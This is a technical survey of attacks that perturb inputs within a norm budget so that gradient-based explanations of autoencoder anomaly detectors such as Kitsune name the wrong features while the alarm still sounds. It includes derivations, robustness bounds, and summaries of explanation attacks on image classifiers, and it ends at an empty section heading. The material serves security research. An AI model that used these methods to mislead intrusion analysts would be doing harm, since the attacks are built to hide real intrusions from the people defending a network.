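# Attacks on gradient-based explanations of anomaly detectors within a norm bound

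## Anomaly detectors, their explanations and the attacker's aim

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and flags inputs that differ from them. Network operators use anomaly detectors to catch intrusions, and maintenance crews use them to find failing equipment. The detector computes an anomaly score for each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An alarm alone gives an analyst little information, so many systems add an explainer, a procedure that identifies the input features (such as packet rate or temperature) most responsible for the score.

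The explainer's output depends on the input too, and it can change sharply when the input changes slightly. An intruder who controls part of the input may be able to exploit this so that the detector still raises an alarm but the analyst sees a different list of responsible features. Most published attacks of this kind target image classifiers. The one detailed study of an unsupervised anomaly detector, which learns without labelled examples of attacks, dates from 2021.

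### Detection by reconstruction error

Many unsupervised detectors are autoencoders, neural networks that output a copy of their input. The middle of the network is narrower than its ends, so it cannot simply pass every number through. To copy well it has to exploit regularities among the features. Engineers train it on normal data only, with the result that it copies normal inputs closely and copies unfamiliar ones badly. The distance between input and copy is the reconstruction error, and it serves as the anomaly score:

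$$S(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

Here $x$ is the input, with $n$ features, and $\hat{x}$ is the copy. Some systems take the square root of the average instead of the sum, which leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged.

*Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) presented a network intrusion detector of this type that is light enough to run on a Raspberry Pi. For every packet, Kitsune computes 23 statistics about recent traffic over each of five time windows, from the last 100 milliseconds to the last minute, for a total of 115. They describe the size, number and timing of packets, grouped by sender, by pair of hosts and by individual connection. This context matters because a single packet rarely looks odd. A request to open a connection may be harmless, or it may be one of millions sent to overwhelm a server. A surveillance camera's packets may all be legitimate, but if their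 timing becomes irregular, someone may be intercepting them.

Kitsune sorts the 115 statistics into groups of correlated features and gives each group its own small autoencoder. A final autoencoder takes the errors of the small ones as input, and its reconstruction error is the anomaly score. During training, on traffic that the operator assumes is clean, Kitsune records the highest score, $\phi$. Afterwards it raises an alert whenever a score reaches $\phi\beta$, where the operator sets $\beta$ at 1 or higher. Each term in the final autoencoder's error corresponds to a group of statistics, so a gradient-based explainer has to work back through both layers of autoencoders to get from the score to a particular packet rate.

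### From a score to a list of features

Even with a single autoencoder, naming the features with the largest squared errors is an unreliable way to explain an anomaly, because the reconstruction of one feature depends on all the others. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a prescription for a large quantity of painkillers, written for a 30-year-old man with no other illnesses and a recent car accident. If the quantity has a large error, the method computes which other entries in the record influenced the reconstructed quantity, since the anomaly may lie in the combination of entries.

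An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, that says how much each contributed to the score. The simplest comes from the gradient, the rate at which the score rises as each feature rises. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, credit Simonyan and colleagues with the idea, which those authors proposed in 2013 for image classifiers under the name saliency map. For the sum of squares above, the gradient is

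$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}=2(x_i-\hat{x}_i)-2\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\hat{x}_j)\frac{\partial \hat{x}_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The first term is the feature's own error. The second, which the shortcut leaves out, measures how much the feature changes the copies of all features, including its own.

Gradient × input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of the corresponding feature. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that, to a first approximation, this compares the input with a reference of all zeros. Zero is a sensible reference for a black image background, but a packet rate of zero may mean that the network is down.

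Integrated gradients make the reference explicit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, draw a straight line from a chosen baseline $x'$ to the input and add up the gradient along it:

$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions then sum exactly to $S(x)-S(x')$. Integrated gradients can also credit a feature whose plain gradient is zero because the function has flattened out. For example, the function $1-\max(0,1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a saliency map gives the only feature no credit, while integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 give it an attribution of 1.

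DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, reaches a similar result without the integral. At each neuron with a single input, it replaces the derivative with a ratio of finite differences, the change in output over the change in input relative to the reference, and multiplies these ratios backwards through the network. Its attributions also add up to the difference in score. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks computing the same function can receive different DeepLIFT attributions, because the chain rule does not hold for finite differences.

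Shrikumar and colleagues' own criticism of gradients is more directly relevant to attacks. Suppose a neuron outputs zero until its input exceeds 10. Gradient × input gives the feature an attribution of zero just below 10 and slightly more than 10 just above it, although the output has barely changed. The DeepLIFT attribution grows smoothly from zero. An attacker with a small budget would look for jumps like the one in gradient × input.

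A toy detector shows how much the choice of reference matters. Suppose that two features are always equal in normal data, and that the autoencoder replaces both values in any pair with their average. It reconstructs the input (0.9, 0.1) as (0.5, 0.5), so the score is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.

| Attribution | Reference | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| Gradient × input | (0, 0), implied | 0.72 | −0.08 |
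| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.32 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | (0.9, 0.9) | 0 | 0.32 |

All the references in the table are normal points with a score of zero. The explanation attributes the whole anomaly to feature 1 with one reference and to feature 2 with another, and the detector provides no basis for deciding which attribution is right.

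### Why a deviation needs a reference

A classifier trained on labelled attacks has learned something about each kind, so an explanation of its output can point to the features that the input shares with, say, port scans. An explanation of an autoencoder trained on clean traffic can't do this, because the autoencoder has learned nothing about port scans. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) therefore conclude in *DeepAID* that the explainer should answer "why a certain anomaly is not considered as normal". Answering that requires a normal point to compare the anomaly with.

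Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, reach the same conclusion from cognitive science research, which suggests that people understand an event better when they can contrast it with one that did not happen. They take the training data that the detector rates as most normal, choose the point nearest to the anomaly as the baseline and run integrated gradients from there. They want a technician who looks after thousands of devices to be able to use the attribution to diagnose and repair a fault.

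Sipple and Youssef also describe a case much like the toy table. An anomaly is equally far from two clusters of normal data, and its attribution is (0, 1) against one cluster and (1, 0) against the other. They consider both valid, and prove that small shifts of the baseline within one cluster make little difference. They do not discuss attackers, but if an input is near the midline between two clusters, a small perturbation can change which baseline is nearest, and so switch the explanation.

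DeepAID belongs to a family that can be called reference-search explainers. These start at or near the anomaly, search step by step for a nearby input that the detector scores as normal, and return the features in which that input differs from the anomaly.

### Measuring both changes

An attack of this kind makes a small change to the input to cause a large change in the explanation, and each change needs a measure.

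The change to the input is a vector $\delta$, and the perturbation budget limits its size in a stated norm. For $\delta=(0.3,\,0,\,-0.4,\,0)$, the ℓ0 norm, which is not strictly a norm despite its name, counts the changed features and equals 2. The ℓ1 norm sums the absolute changes, giving 0.7. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{0.09+0.16}=0.5$, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, 0.4.

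How much change a budget allows depends on the norm. If all 115 Kitsune statistics run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 lets an attacker change every one of them by up to 0.01. Changing them all by 0.01 gives a perturbation with an ℓ1 norm of 1.15 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.11, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.01 is far tighter.

Analysts usually read only the top-K set, the K features with the largest attributions, rather than all 115 attributions. The Jaccard similarity of two such sets is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no features in common.

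Jaccard similarity can take only a few values when K is small. With K = 5, replacing one feature leaves four shared out of six, or 0.67, and replacing two leaves three out of seven, or 0.43. A single pair of sets cannot score between 0.67 and 1, so an average of 0.9 over many alerts usually means that only a minority of the lists changed. Jaccard similarity also ignores order. An attack that moves the true cause from first place to fifth still scores 1, although a hurried analyst might well act on only the first feature listed.

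### The attacker's problem

Let $A$ be the explainer, $D$ a measure of how far two attributions differ (one minus the Jaccard similarity of their top-K sets, for instance), $\varepsilon$ the budget and $t$ the alarm threshold. The attacker starts from an input $x$ that the detector flags, and solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(A(x+\delta),\,A(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\;\text{ and }\;S(x+\delta)\ge t$$

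This version is untargeted: any wrong explanation will do. A targeted attacker picks a particular false explanation and minimises the distance to it.

Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK* (systematization of knowledge), a survey of attacks on explanation methods, call this type of attack prediction-preserving because the model's verdict doesn't change. Their general formula penalizes a change in the verdict, and the attacker trades this penalty against the change in the explanation. For a detector with one threshold, it is more natural to require that the verdict stay the same, since the alarm either sounds or doesn't. This condition is easy to forget, and the attack that Han and colleagues tested on DeepAID has a norm budget but does not require the alarm to remain.

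Without that requirement, the attack can become evasion, the better-known attack on detectors, in which the intruder pushes the score below the threshold so that there is no alert to explain. An intruder who can do that within the budget would normally prefer it. The attack on the explanation therefore matters most for inputs whose score is so far above the threshold that a small change cannot bring it below. For these inputs, the condition $S(x+\delta)\ge t$ does not restrict the attacker, who can use the whole budget to move the attribution.

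Noppel and Wressnegger describe a different kind of attack, in which the attacker alters a network's weights to make its explanations wrong while preserving its accuracy on test data. The manipulation can affect every later input, or it can invert the explanation only when a trigger appears in the input. It requires access to the model or its training, which someone who only sends packets across a network does not have. The strongest adversary in their scheme controls the entire system and can report explanations taken from a different model that looks more acceptable, so the attacker may be the operator. The norm-bounded attack leaves the detector and the explainer as their owner installed them, so an integrity check on the software would not detect it.

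The attacker wastes the analyst's time and may cause a wrong diagnosis. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of explanation in security work, write that a sound explanation of a port-scan alert would show many short connections with few successful logins, so an analyst reading it would know what to look for.

Han and colleagues show three explanations of Kitsune alerts with K = 5, each with an expert's interpretation. For a scan of the local network, the listed features include a packet count of around 100,000 from one sender, against 10,000 in the normal reference, and packet lengths that hardly vary. The expert concludes from these features that the alert is a scan. The explanation of another alert lists five covariance and correlation statistics with values around $10^{28}$, which the expert attributes to a bug in the code that computes the features, making the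 alert a false alarm. A top-K set can thus be the reason an analyst closes a case. An attacker would want the explanation of a real intrusion to resemble the second list instead of the first. A small perturbation could not produce a value of $10^{28}$, however, so an analyst who checks the values as well as the feature names has some protection.

A list of features can mislead even when no one has tampered with it. The feature names in these examples contain numbers such as 5.0 and 0.1, which Han and colleagues interpret as seconds. The numbers are almost certainly Kitsune's decay rates. In Mirsky and colleagues' design, a rate of 5 corresponds to a window of 100 milliseconds and a rate of 0.1 to a window of 10 seconds. If so, the expert who called the scan "long-term (5 sec)" mistook a short window for a long one.

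To solve the maximisation by following gradients, the attacker must know the detector's architecture and weights, the explainer and its settings, and the threshold. Researchers usually assume the attacker knows all of this, because a defence should hold even against someone who has studied it. An attack built with such knowledge of the defence is called adaptive. The assumption is generous for Kitsune, because each copy derives its feature grouping, scaling and weights from the traffic of the network it monitors, and the public source code does not include them. An outsider would have to steal the trained detector or imitate it using similar traffic.

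The formula also lets the attacker set each feature directly. A real intruder changes features by sending packets, and one extra packet changes counts and sizes across several groupings and all five time windows at once. Many of the vectors $\delta$ within the budget therefore don't correspond to any traffic that could be sent.

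## What the mathematics says about how far an explanation can move

A few lines of algebra solve the attacker's problem for a linear autoencoder, though nobody can write down the solution for a deep one. The linear solution makes it easier to judge the bounds that researchers have published for deep networks.

### The linear case

A linear autoencoder has no activation functions, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, recall a result that Baldi and Hornik published in 1989. When such a network has reached its best possible fit to centred data, it projects every input onto the first few principal components, the directions in which the normal data vary most. The copy is $\hat{x}=Px$, where $P$ is a symmetric matrix with $P^2=P$. Let $R=I-P$, so that $Rx$ is the residual, the part of the input that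 the copy misses. Then

$$S(x)=\|x-Px\|^2=\|Rx\|^2,\qquad \nabla S(x)=2Rx$$

and a change $\delta$ moves the gradient by exactly $2R\delta$, however large $\delta$ is. The gradient's second term, for each feature's influence on the copies, is zero here because $PR=0$, so ranking features by the size of the gradient is the same as ranking them by their own errors.

If $\delta$ lies within the subspace of normal data, $R\delta=0$ and neither the score nor the explanation changes. Bouman and Heskes use this to prove that inputs arbitrarily far from the training data can have zero reconstruction error. Such inputs raise no alarm, so they are useful for evasion but not for attacking explanations.

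How large must $\delta$ be to make two features swap places in the ranking? The answer below is an original derivation, not a published result. Let $g=2Rx$ be the gradient, and suppose that $g_i$ and $g_j$ have the same sign. The perturbation changes their difference by $2(R_i-R_j)\cdot\delta$, where $R_i$ is the $i$-th row of $R$. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation with $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$ can make the product $(R_i-R_j)\cdot\delta$ at most $\varepsilon\|R_i-R_j\|_q$ in size, where $1/p+1/q=1$, and some perturbation always reaches this maximum. The ranks therefore tie at a budget of

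$$\varepsilon_{ij}=\frac{|g_i-g_j|}{2\,\|R_i-R_j\|_q}$$

provided that neither attribution changes sign on the way. The norm with index $q$ is the dual norm. It is ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ budget, ℓ∞ for an ℓ1 budget, and ℓ2 for an ℓ2 budget. For features with opposite signs, the numerator becomes the difference between the absolute values and the denominator uses $R_i+R_j$. The top-K set changes at the lowest such budget among all pairs with one feature on the list and one off it.

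In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) derive a similar formula for classifiers by adapting a result by Hein and Andriushchenko about class labels. Their formula is the gap between two attributions divided by the norm of the difference between two rows of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian of the linear detector's score is $2R$, so the two ratios match. Chen and colleagues wanted to train networks to make the ratio large, but the training could hardly converge.

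### A worked example

Suppose that four sensors measure the same temperature, scaled to run from 0 to 1. In normal operation they agree, and the autoencoder replaces each reading with the average of the four. One day they read

$$x=(0.95,\;0.80,\;0.35,\;0.30)$$

The average is 0.60, so the residual is (0.35, 0.20, −0.25, −0.30) and the gradient is (0.70, 0.40, −0.50, −0.60). The score is 0.315, and the top-2 set by absolute value is {1, 4}.

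Features 3 and 4 have the closest attributions on either side of the cut, with a gap of 0.10. The difference between their rows of $R$ is (0, 0, 1, −1). To swap them, the attacker lowers sensor 3 and raises sensor 4, each by just over 0.025. The gradient becomes roughly (0.70, 0.40, −0.55, −0.55), with feature 3 slightly ahead of feature 4, so the top-2 set becomes {1, 3}. Its Jaccard similarity with the original set is 1/3.

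The score falls only from 0.315 to about 0.314, so the alarm stops only if the threshold lies between those values. Even then, the attacker can restore the original score by raising sensor 1 by about 0.002. An ℓ∞ bound allows this without reducing the changes to other sensors, because sensor 1 was still below its limit.

| Budget norm | Dual norm of $R_3-R_4$ | Smallest budget in the example | Lowest possible budget with 115 features |
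|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 0.025 | gap ÷ 17.2 |
| ℓ2 | 1.41 | 0.035 | gap ÷ 2.83 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.05 | gap ÷ 2.41 |

With an ℓ1 budget, the attacker could apply the whole 0.05 to one sensor. Lowering sensor 3 by 0.05 also lowers the average, which raises the residuals of the other three sensors and leaves sensors 3 and 4 tied at −0.575. An attacker who controls only one sensor can therefore change the list, but needs twice the ℓ∞ budget.

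The last column of the table, also an original derivation, covers every linear autoencoder with as many features as Kitsune. Because $R$ is a projection, $v=R_i-R_j$ satisfies $\|v\|_2^2=v_i-v_j$, so it lies on a sphere of radius $1/\sqrt2$. On that sphere, its ℓ1 norm is at most $1+\sqrt{n/2}$, its ℓ2 norm at most $\sqrt2$ and its ℓ∞ norm at most $1/2+1/\sqrt2$. Only the ℓ1 bound grows with the number of features $n$. A detector with many correlated features can therefore be much more fragile under an ℓ∞ budget than the four sensors are. The ℓ2 budget in the example is already as low as it can be for that gap.

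Random noise is a much weaker test than an attack of the same length, so an explanation that stays the same under noise may still change under attack. If $\delta$ has Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ and points in a random direction, it typically changes the gap between two attributions by $2\varepsilon\|R_i-R_j\|_2/\sqrt n$. With 115 features, the best direction changes the gap by about 11 times as much.

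Integrated gradients do not help in this example. If the baseline is the nearest normal point, $Px$, the attribution of feature $i$ is $(Rx)_i^2$. The four attributions are 0.1225, 0.04, 0.0625 and 0.09. They rank the features in the same order as the gradient, and changing that order takes the same budget.

The attack also shows how poorly distance measures capture changes in a top-K set. The gradient has turned by only 3.6 degrees, so the cosine similarity between the two attributions is 0.998. A researcher relying on that measure might conclude that the explanation was stable, although half the top-K list has changed.

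Chen and colleagues found the same mismatch in neural networks. They attacked unprotected classifiers either by maximising the squared distance between the original and altered explanations or by pushing the top features below the others. On ADHD, a dataset of graphs, 81.1% of the top 50 features stayed in the top 50 under the first attack, but only 45.5% did under the second. On the Adult dataset, however, about 88% of the top eight features stayed in the top eight under either attack.

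Their stability measure, thickness, averages the gap between two attributions along the straight line from the input to a perturbed input. A positive thickness therefore does not prove that the attributions keep their order at the perturbed input. In the linear sensor example, the gap shrinks steadily from 0.10 to 0, so the average is 0.05 even though the ranks tie at the end.

### Deep autoencoders

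A deep autoencoder computes a nonlinear copy $f(x)$. Let $r=x-f(x)$ be the residual and $J$ the Jacobian of $f$, the matrix of derivatives $\partial f_k/\partial x_i$. In this notation, the gradient of the score, already given feature by feature, and its Hessian are

$$\nabla S=2(I-J)^{\top}r,\qquad H=2(I-J)^{\top}(I-J)-2\sum_{k=1}^{n}r_k\nabla^2 f_k$$

Applying this standard calculus to explanations of anomalies is an original step. A small change $\delta$ moves the gradient by about $H\delta$. The first term of $H$ corresponds to the $2R$ of the linear case. The second sums the curvature of the autoencoder's outputs, each weighted by its residual. Normal data has residuals close to zero, so the curvature term has little effect, but an anomaly has large residuals, so the term can dominate.

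The gradient also grows with the residual, so the larger curvature term does not by itself make the explanations of severe anomalies especially fragile. If the residual doubles while $J$ and the curvature of $f$ stay the same, the gradient and the curvature term both double, and the first term of $H$ does not change. Relative to the gradient, the first term then has half its former effect, and the curvature term has the same effect as before.

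In the linear case, where only the first term exists, an anomaly twice as far from normal in the same direction therefore needs twice the budget. Curvature can remove this protection completely. Suppose that normal data lie on the parabola $x_2=x_1^2$, which is also one of the shapes on which Bouman and Heskes train small autoencoders. Let the copy be $f(x)=(x_1,\,x_1^2)$, which is perfect for normal inputs. The score is then $(x_2-x_1^2)^2$ and its gradient is

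$$\nabla S=2(x_2-x_1^2)\,(-2x_1,\;1)$$

The residual only scales this vector. Feature 1 ranks first if $|x_1|$ is greater than 0.5, and feature 2 ranks first if it is smaller. At the input (0.49, 1.24), the gradient is about (−1.96, 2.00), so feature 2 ranks first. Raising $x_1$ to 0.51 changes the gradient to about (−2.00, 1.96), so feature 1 ranks first. At (0.49, 2.24), the residual is twice as large, but the attacker still needs a budget of just over 0.01 to raise $x_1$ past 0.5.

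In a real network, $J$ and the curvature also vary with the input, and training does little to control them where anomalies lie. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a function known only on a surface, such as the set of normal inputs, can be extended to the whole space with any derivatives at right angles to that surface. The paper uses this theorem to show how someone could train a model to give false explanations, but it also matters for honestly trained detectors. Two autoencoders that copy all normal data equally well can have quite different gradients at the same anomaly. How fragile the explanation is there depends partly on the architecture and the random initial weights, so measurements on one trained detector may not carry over to another.

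Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU autoencoder divides the input space into regions and is linear, plus a constant, within each. Inside a region, the curvature term is zero and the gradient moves by exactly $2(I-J)^{\top}(I-J)\delta$. At a boundary, the Jacobian changes from $J$ to $J'$, so the gradient jumps by $-2(J'-J)^{\top}r$. Like the curvature term, this jump is proportional to the residual. Bouman and Heskes suspect that autoencoders often behave linearly beyond the range of their training data. If so, there may be fewer boundaries near anomalies far from that data.

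In a ReLU classifier, the second derivatives of the output are zero almost everywhere, so an attack by gradient descent has no direction to follow. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, therefore replace ReLU during the attack with softplus, a smooth approximation, and test the finished perturbation on the original network. The squared error of an autoencoder keeps its first Hessian term without this replacement, so an attack can make progress inside a region, but it gets no information about the jumps at the boundaries. It may fail for lack of this information rather than because the explanation is stable.

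### Curvature and fragile explanations

Dombrowski and colleagues explain fragility geometrically. Consider all inputs to which a network gives the same output. They form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. An attacker who wants to keep the output fixed has to move along this surface, so the explanation can change quickly only if the surface bends sharply. For softplus networks whose gradient is nowhere shorter than some $c>0$ near the input, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

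$$\|n(x)-n(x')\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(x,x')\le\beta C\,d(x,x')$$

Here $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface nearby, and $d$ is the distance between the two inputs measured along the surface. The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply softplus bends, and softplus approaches ReLU as $\beta$ goes to infinity. The factor $C$ depends on the weights. Two inputs can be close in a straight line but far apart along a strongly bent surface, and the bound then permits a large change.

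In the proof, the curvature comes from the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient. For the linear detector, this gives a curvature of $1/\sqrt S$ at an input with score $S$, or 1.78 in the sensor example. The surfaces of equal score are spheres around the normal data, extended in the directions that the autoencoder copies perfectly, and a higher score means a larger and flatter sphere. Every flagged input has a score of at least $t$, so the curvature there is at most $1/\sqrt t$. On the parabola, the surfaces of equal score are copies of the parabola shifted up or down, so they bend equally sharply however far they are shifted.

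A deep autoencoder has no such guarantee, because the gradient $2(I-J)^{\top}r$ can be close to zero even when the residual $r$ is large. For example, this happens at a peak of the score between two clusters of normal data. The detector may clearly flag a point there as anomalous, but the gradient has no stable direction, and a tiny perturbation can turn it towards either cluster.

Fixing the output is also stricter than necessary for a detector, whose score only has to stay above the threshold. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues drop this restriction in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020). If the Frobenius norm of the Hessian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) never exceeds $H^*$, the gradient changes by at most $H^*$ times the length of any path between the original and perturbed inputs. For a straight path, that length is the Euclidean norm of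 the perturbation.

The 2020 paper also bounds the Hessian using the network's weights and the derivatives of its activation functions. Its theorem does not cover a reconstruction error directly, because the derivative of a square has no upper limit. One can apply it to each output of the autoencoder instead and combine the results by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is another original step:

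$$\|H\|\le2\|I-J\|^2+2\|r\|\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{n}\|\nabla^2f_k\|_F^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

This bound grows with the residual, so any bound that holds across a set of anomalies must be large enough for the one with the largest residual. Dombrowski and colleagues name unsupervised learning as a direction for future work.

Their experiments add Gaussian noise to small photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset and do not search for the worst perturbation. With noise of 2.5% of the pixel range, the average correlation between the old and new explanations of an ordinary network was 0.32 for gradients and 0.53 for integrated gradients. Random noise is a weak test, so an attacker with the same budget could presumably change the explanations more. However, this noise has a Euclidean length of about 1.4 times the full range of a pixel when added to all 3,072 pixel values, so it is not small in every norm.

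### Upper bounds on the movement

The Frobenius norm gives a loose bound when there are many features. For a linear detector with 115 features and a 10-dimensional bottleneck, the resulting bound on the gradient's movement is $2\sqrt{105}\,\varepsilon$, or about $20\varepsilon$, although the true maximum is $2\varepsilon$. In *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, Wang and Kong (2023) get a tighter bound from $\xi_{\max}$, the largest singular value of the attribution's matrix of derivatives. For a saliency map, this matrix is the Hessian. They assume that the attribution is approximately linear in the input within the budget. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attribution then moves a Euclidean distance of at most $\xi_{\max}\varepsilon$. For the linear detector, the assumption holds exactly and $\xi_{\max}=2$, so the bound equals the true maximum.

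The ℓ∞ case is harder. The attacker now searches a box, and the largest movement lies at one of its $2^n$ corners. Wang and Kong describe the problem as a concave quadratic program with box constraints. It is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. They offer two bounds that a computer can calculate easily:

$$\sqrt{n}\,\xi_{\max}\,\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big|(HH^{\top})_{ij}\big|}$$

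They consider the second one tighter because, in their image classifiers, the large entries of $HH^{\top}$ lie mostly on the diagonal. This may not hold for a detector with correlated features. In the sensor example, the first bound is $4\varepsilon$ and the second is $4.90\varepsilon$. The true maximum is $4\varepsilon$, which the attacker reaches by raising two sensors and lowering the other two. Both bounds are valid, so a user can calculate both and take the smaller.

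Neither bound refers to the top-K set, but one can convert them into guarantees about the sensor ranking. If the gradient moves by a Euclidean distance of at most $T$, the gap between two attributions shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,T$. With an ℓ2 budget, this guarantees that the ranking stays the same up to 0.035, which is exactly where it changes. With an ℓ∞ budget, the $4\varepsilon$ bound guarantees the ranking up to 0.018 and the $4.90\varepsilon$ bound up to 0.014, but the ranking stays the same up to 0.025. The ℓ∞ guarantees fall short partly because the perturbation that moves the whole gradient furthest is different from the one that closes a particular gap.

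Wang and Kong also find that, for ℓ2 budgets, forbidding a change of label does not limit the attacker, at least when they consider only the second most likely label. Two opposite perturbations move the explanation furthest, and at least one of them keeps the label. Their argument covers attributions that add up to the output, such as integrated gradients, but a similar argument works for saliency maps of a linear detector. One of the two perturbations does not lower the score, so the alarm stays on. The argument fails for a swap between two chosen features. For example, reversing the perturbation of the sensors would raise the score but widen the gap between features 3 and 4.

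The bounds assume local linearity and can fail where it doesn't hold. In Wang and Kong's tests with ℓ2 attacks on integrated gradients, up to 6.2% of the attacked attributions moved further than the bound for some networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, compared with at most 0.42% for CIFAR-10. They multiply the bound by a correction factor to account for this, and report that none of the ℓ2 attacks exceeded the corrected bound. The factor is a reasonable estimate but not a proven one, because they calculate it by testing only one direction for each image.

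Most of the networks in these tests were trained to make their outputs or explanations robust, which also tends to make the networks smoother. Wang and Kong also replaced ReLU with softplus. An ordinary ReLU autoencoder, whose gradient has jumps that grow with the residual, is likely to violate the assumption more often.

On average, the attacks moved explanations much less than the bound allows. They moved the saliency maps of one robust CIFAR-10 network by an average of 0.09 under the ℓ2 budget, where the mean bound was 0.31, and by 0.41 under the ℓ∞ budget, where it was 0.85. The gap could mean that the bound is loose or that the attack was weak. The ℓ2 attack took only 20 steps, compared with 200 for the ℓ∞ attack.

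### Explainers that take many steps

All of these bounds concern derivatives at or near the input. A reference-search explainer chooses a new reference for each input, so a perturbation can change the explanation by affecting any step of the search.

Suppose that the search starts at $z_0=x$, takes steps $z_{k+1}=z_k-\eta\nabla L(z_k)$ to reduce a loss $L$, and returns the difference $x-z_T$ after $T$ steps. If the loss depends on the input only through the starting point, then

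$$\frac{\partial z_T}{\partial x}=(I-\eta H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta H_1)(I-\eta H_0)$$

where $H_k$ is the Hessian of $L$ at $z_k$. A local bound at the input limits only $H_0$. If every step shrinks the effect of a perturbation by 10%, then after 20 steps only 12% of its effect on the reference remains. If every step enlarges it by 10%, the final effect is 6.7 times the original. Both can happen in the same detector, depending on whether the search moves through a valley of the loss or along a ridge.

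In the linear case, none of this affects the ranking. With the anomaly score as the loss and a small enough step size, the search returns

$$x-z_T=\big(1-(1-2\eta)^T\big)Rx$$

On a linear model, a reference search produces the saliency map multiplied by a positive number, so the features have the same order after one step as after a hundred, and the attacker needs the same budget to change it. If a reference search on a real detector proves more stable than the gradient, the cause must be something the linear model lacks, such as curvature along the path, a random start or a penalty on the number of features in the explanation.

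Some of these additions make the output discontinuous. An explainer that keeps only the K largest differences replaces one feature with another as soon as the second feature's difference exceeds the first's. A search that starts near the midline between two clusters can likewise switch from one to the other. The derivative at the input cannot predict such a jump, because it describes only changes too small to reach it.

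## Attack experiments on classifiers

Researchers first attacked explanations of image classifiers, then reused the loss functions and procedures in attacks on anomaly explanations. A classifier outputs the class with the highest score, so the attacker has to decide what should happen to both the label and the explanation.

### Changing the explanation but not the label

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for the perturbation that changes the explanation most without changing the network's predicted label or changing any pixel by more than ε (an ℓ∞ bound). They attacked saliency maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. For each method, they divided the absolute values of the attributions by their sum, so scaling the whole map up or down does not help an attack.

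The experiments tested three attacks. The top-k attack lowers the combined share of importance given to the k pixels that originally ranked highest. The mass-centre attack moves the explanation map's centre of mass as far as possible, because the centre often captures a viewer's attention. The targeted attack raises the share of importance given to a region that the attacker has chosen. In one example, it shifted importance from a truck to the cloud above it, while the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck.

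The procedure is the same for all three. It starts at the original image $x^0$ and repeats the step

$$x^{p}=\mathrm{clip}\Big(x^{p-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x^0,x^{p-1})\big)\Big)$$

Here $D$ is the objective, $\alpha$ is the step size, and clipping moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the nearest permitted value. Ghorbani and colleagues ran 300 steps of size 0.5. With ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, a pixel can reach its limit in 16 steps, so most of the remaining steps only change which pixels go up and which go down. The label matters only at the end, when the attack returns the intermediate image with the largest $D$ among those that keep the original label. For ReLU networks, the attack calculates its gradients with softplus, as Dombrowski and colleagues also do.

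The main test used 512 photographs from the standard ImageNet collection that a small network, SqueezeNet, had classified correctly. As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues moved each pixel up or down by ε at random. With ε = 8, this noise alone left an average of less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels in the top 1,000 for all three explainers. The top-k and mass-centre attacks reduced the overlap by similar amounts, and both were far more effective than noise. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three explainers to attack.

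Kamath, Mittal and colleagues later ran the top-k attack against integrated gradients on other datasets in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), about 40% of the 100 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 100. The budgets were 0.3 and 0.1 of the pixel range, much larger than 8 out of 255. On sample photographs of flowers, with a budget of 8 out of 255, the overlap ranged from 4% to 45%. If two lists of equal length share a fraction $p$ of their entries, their Jaccard similarity is $p/(2-p)$, so an overlap of 40% corresponds to a similarity of 0.25.

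### Changing the label but not the explanation

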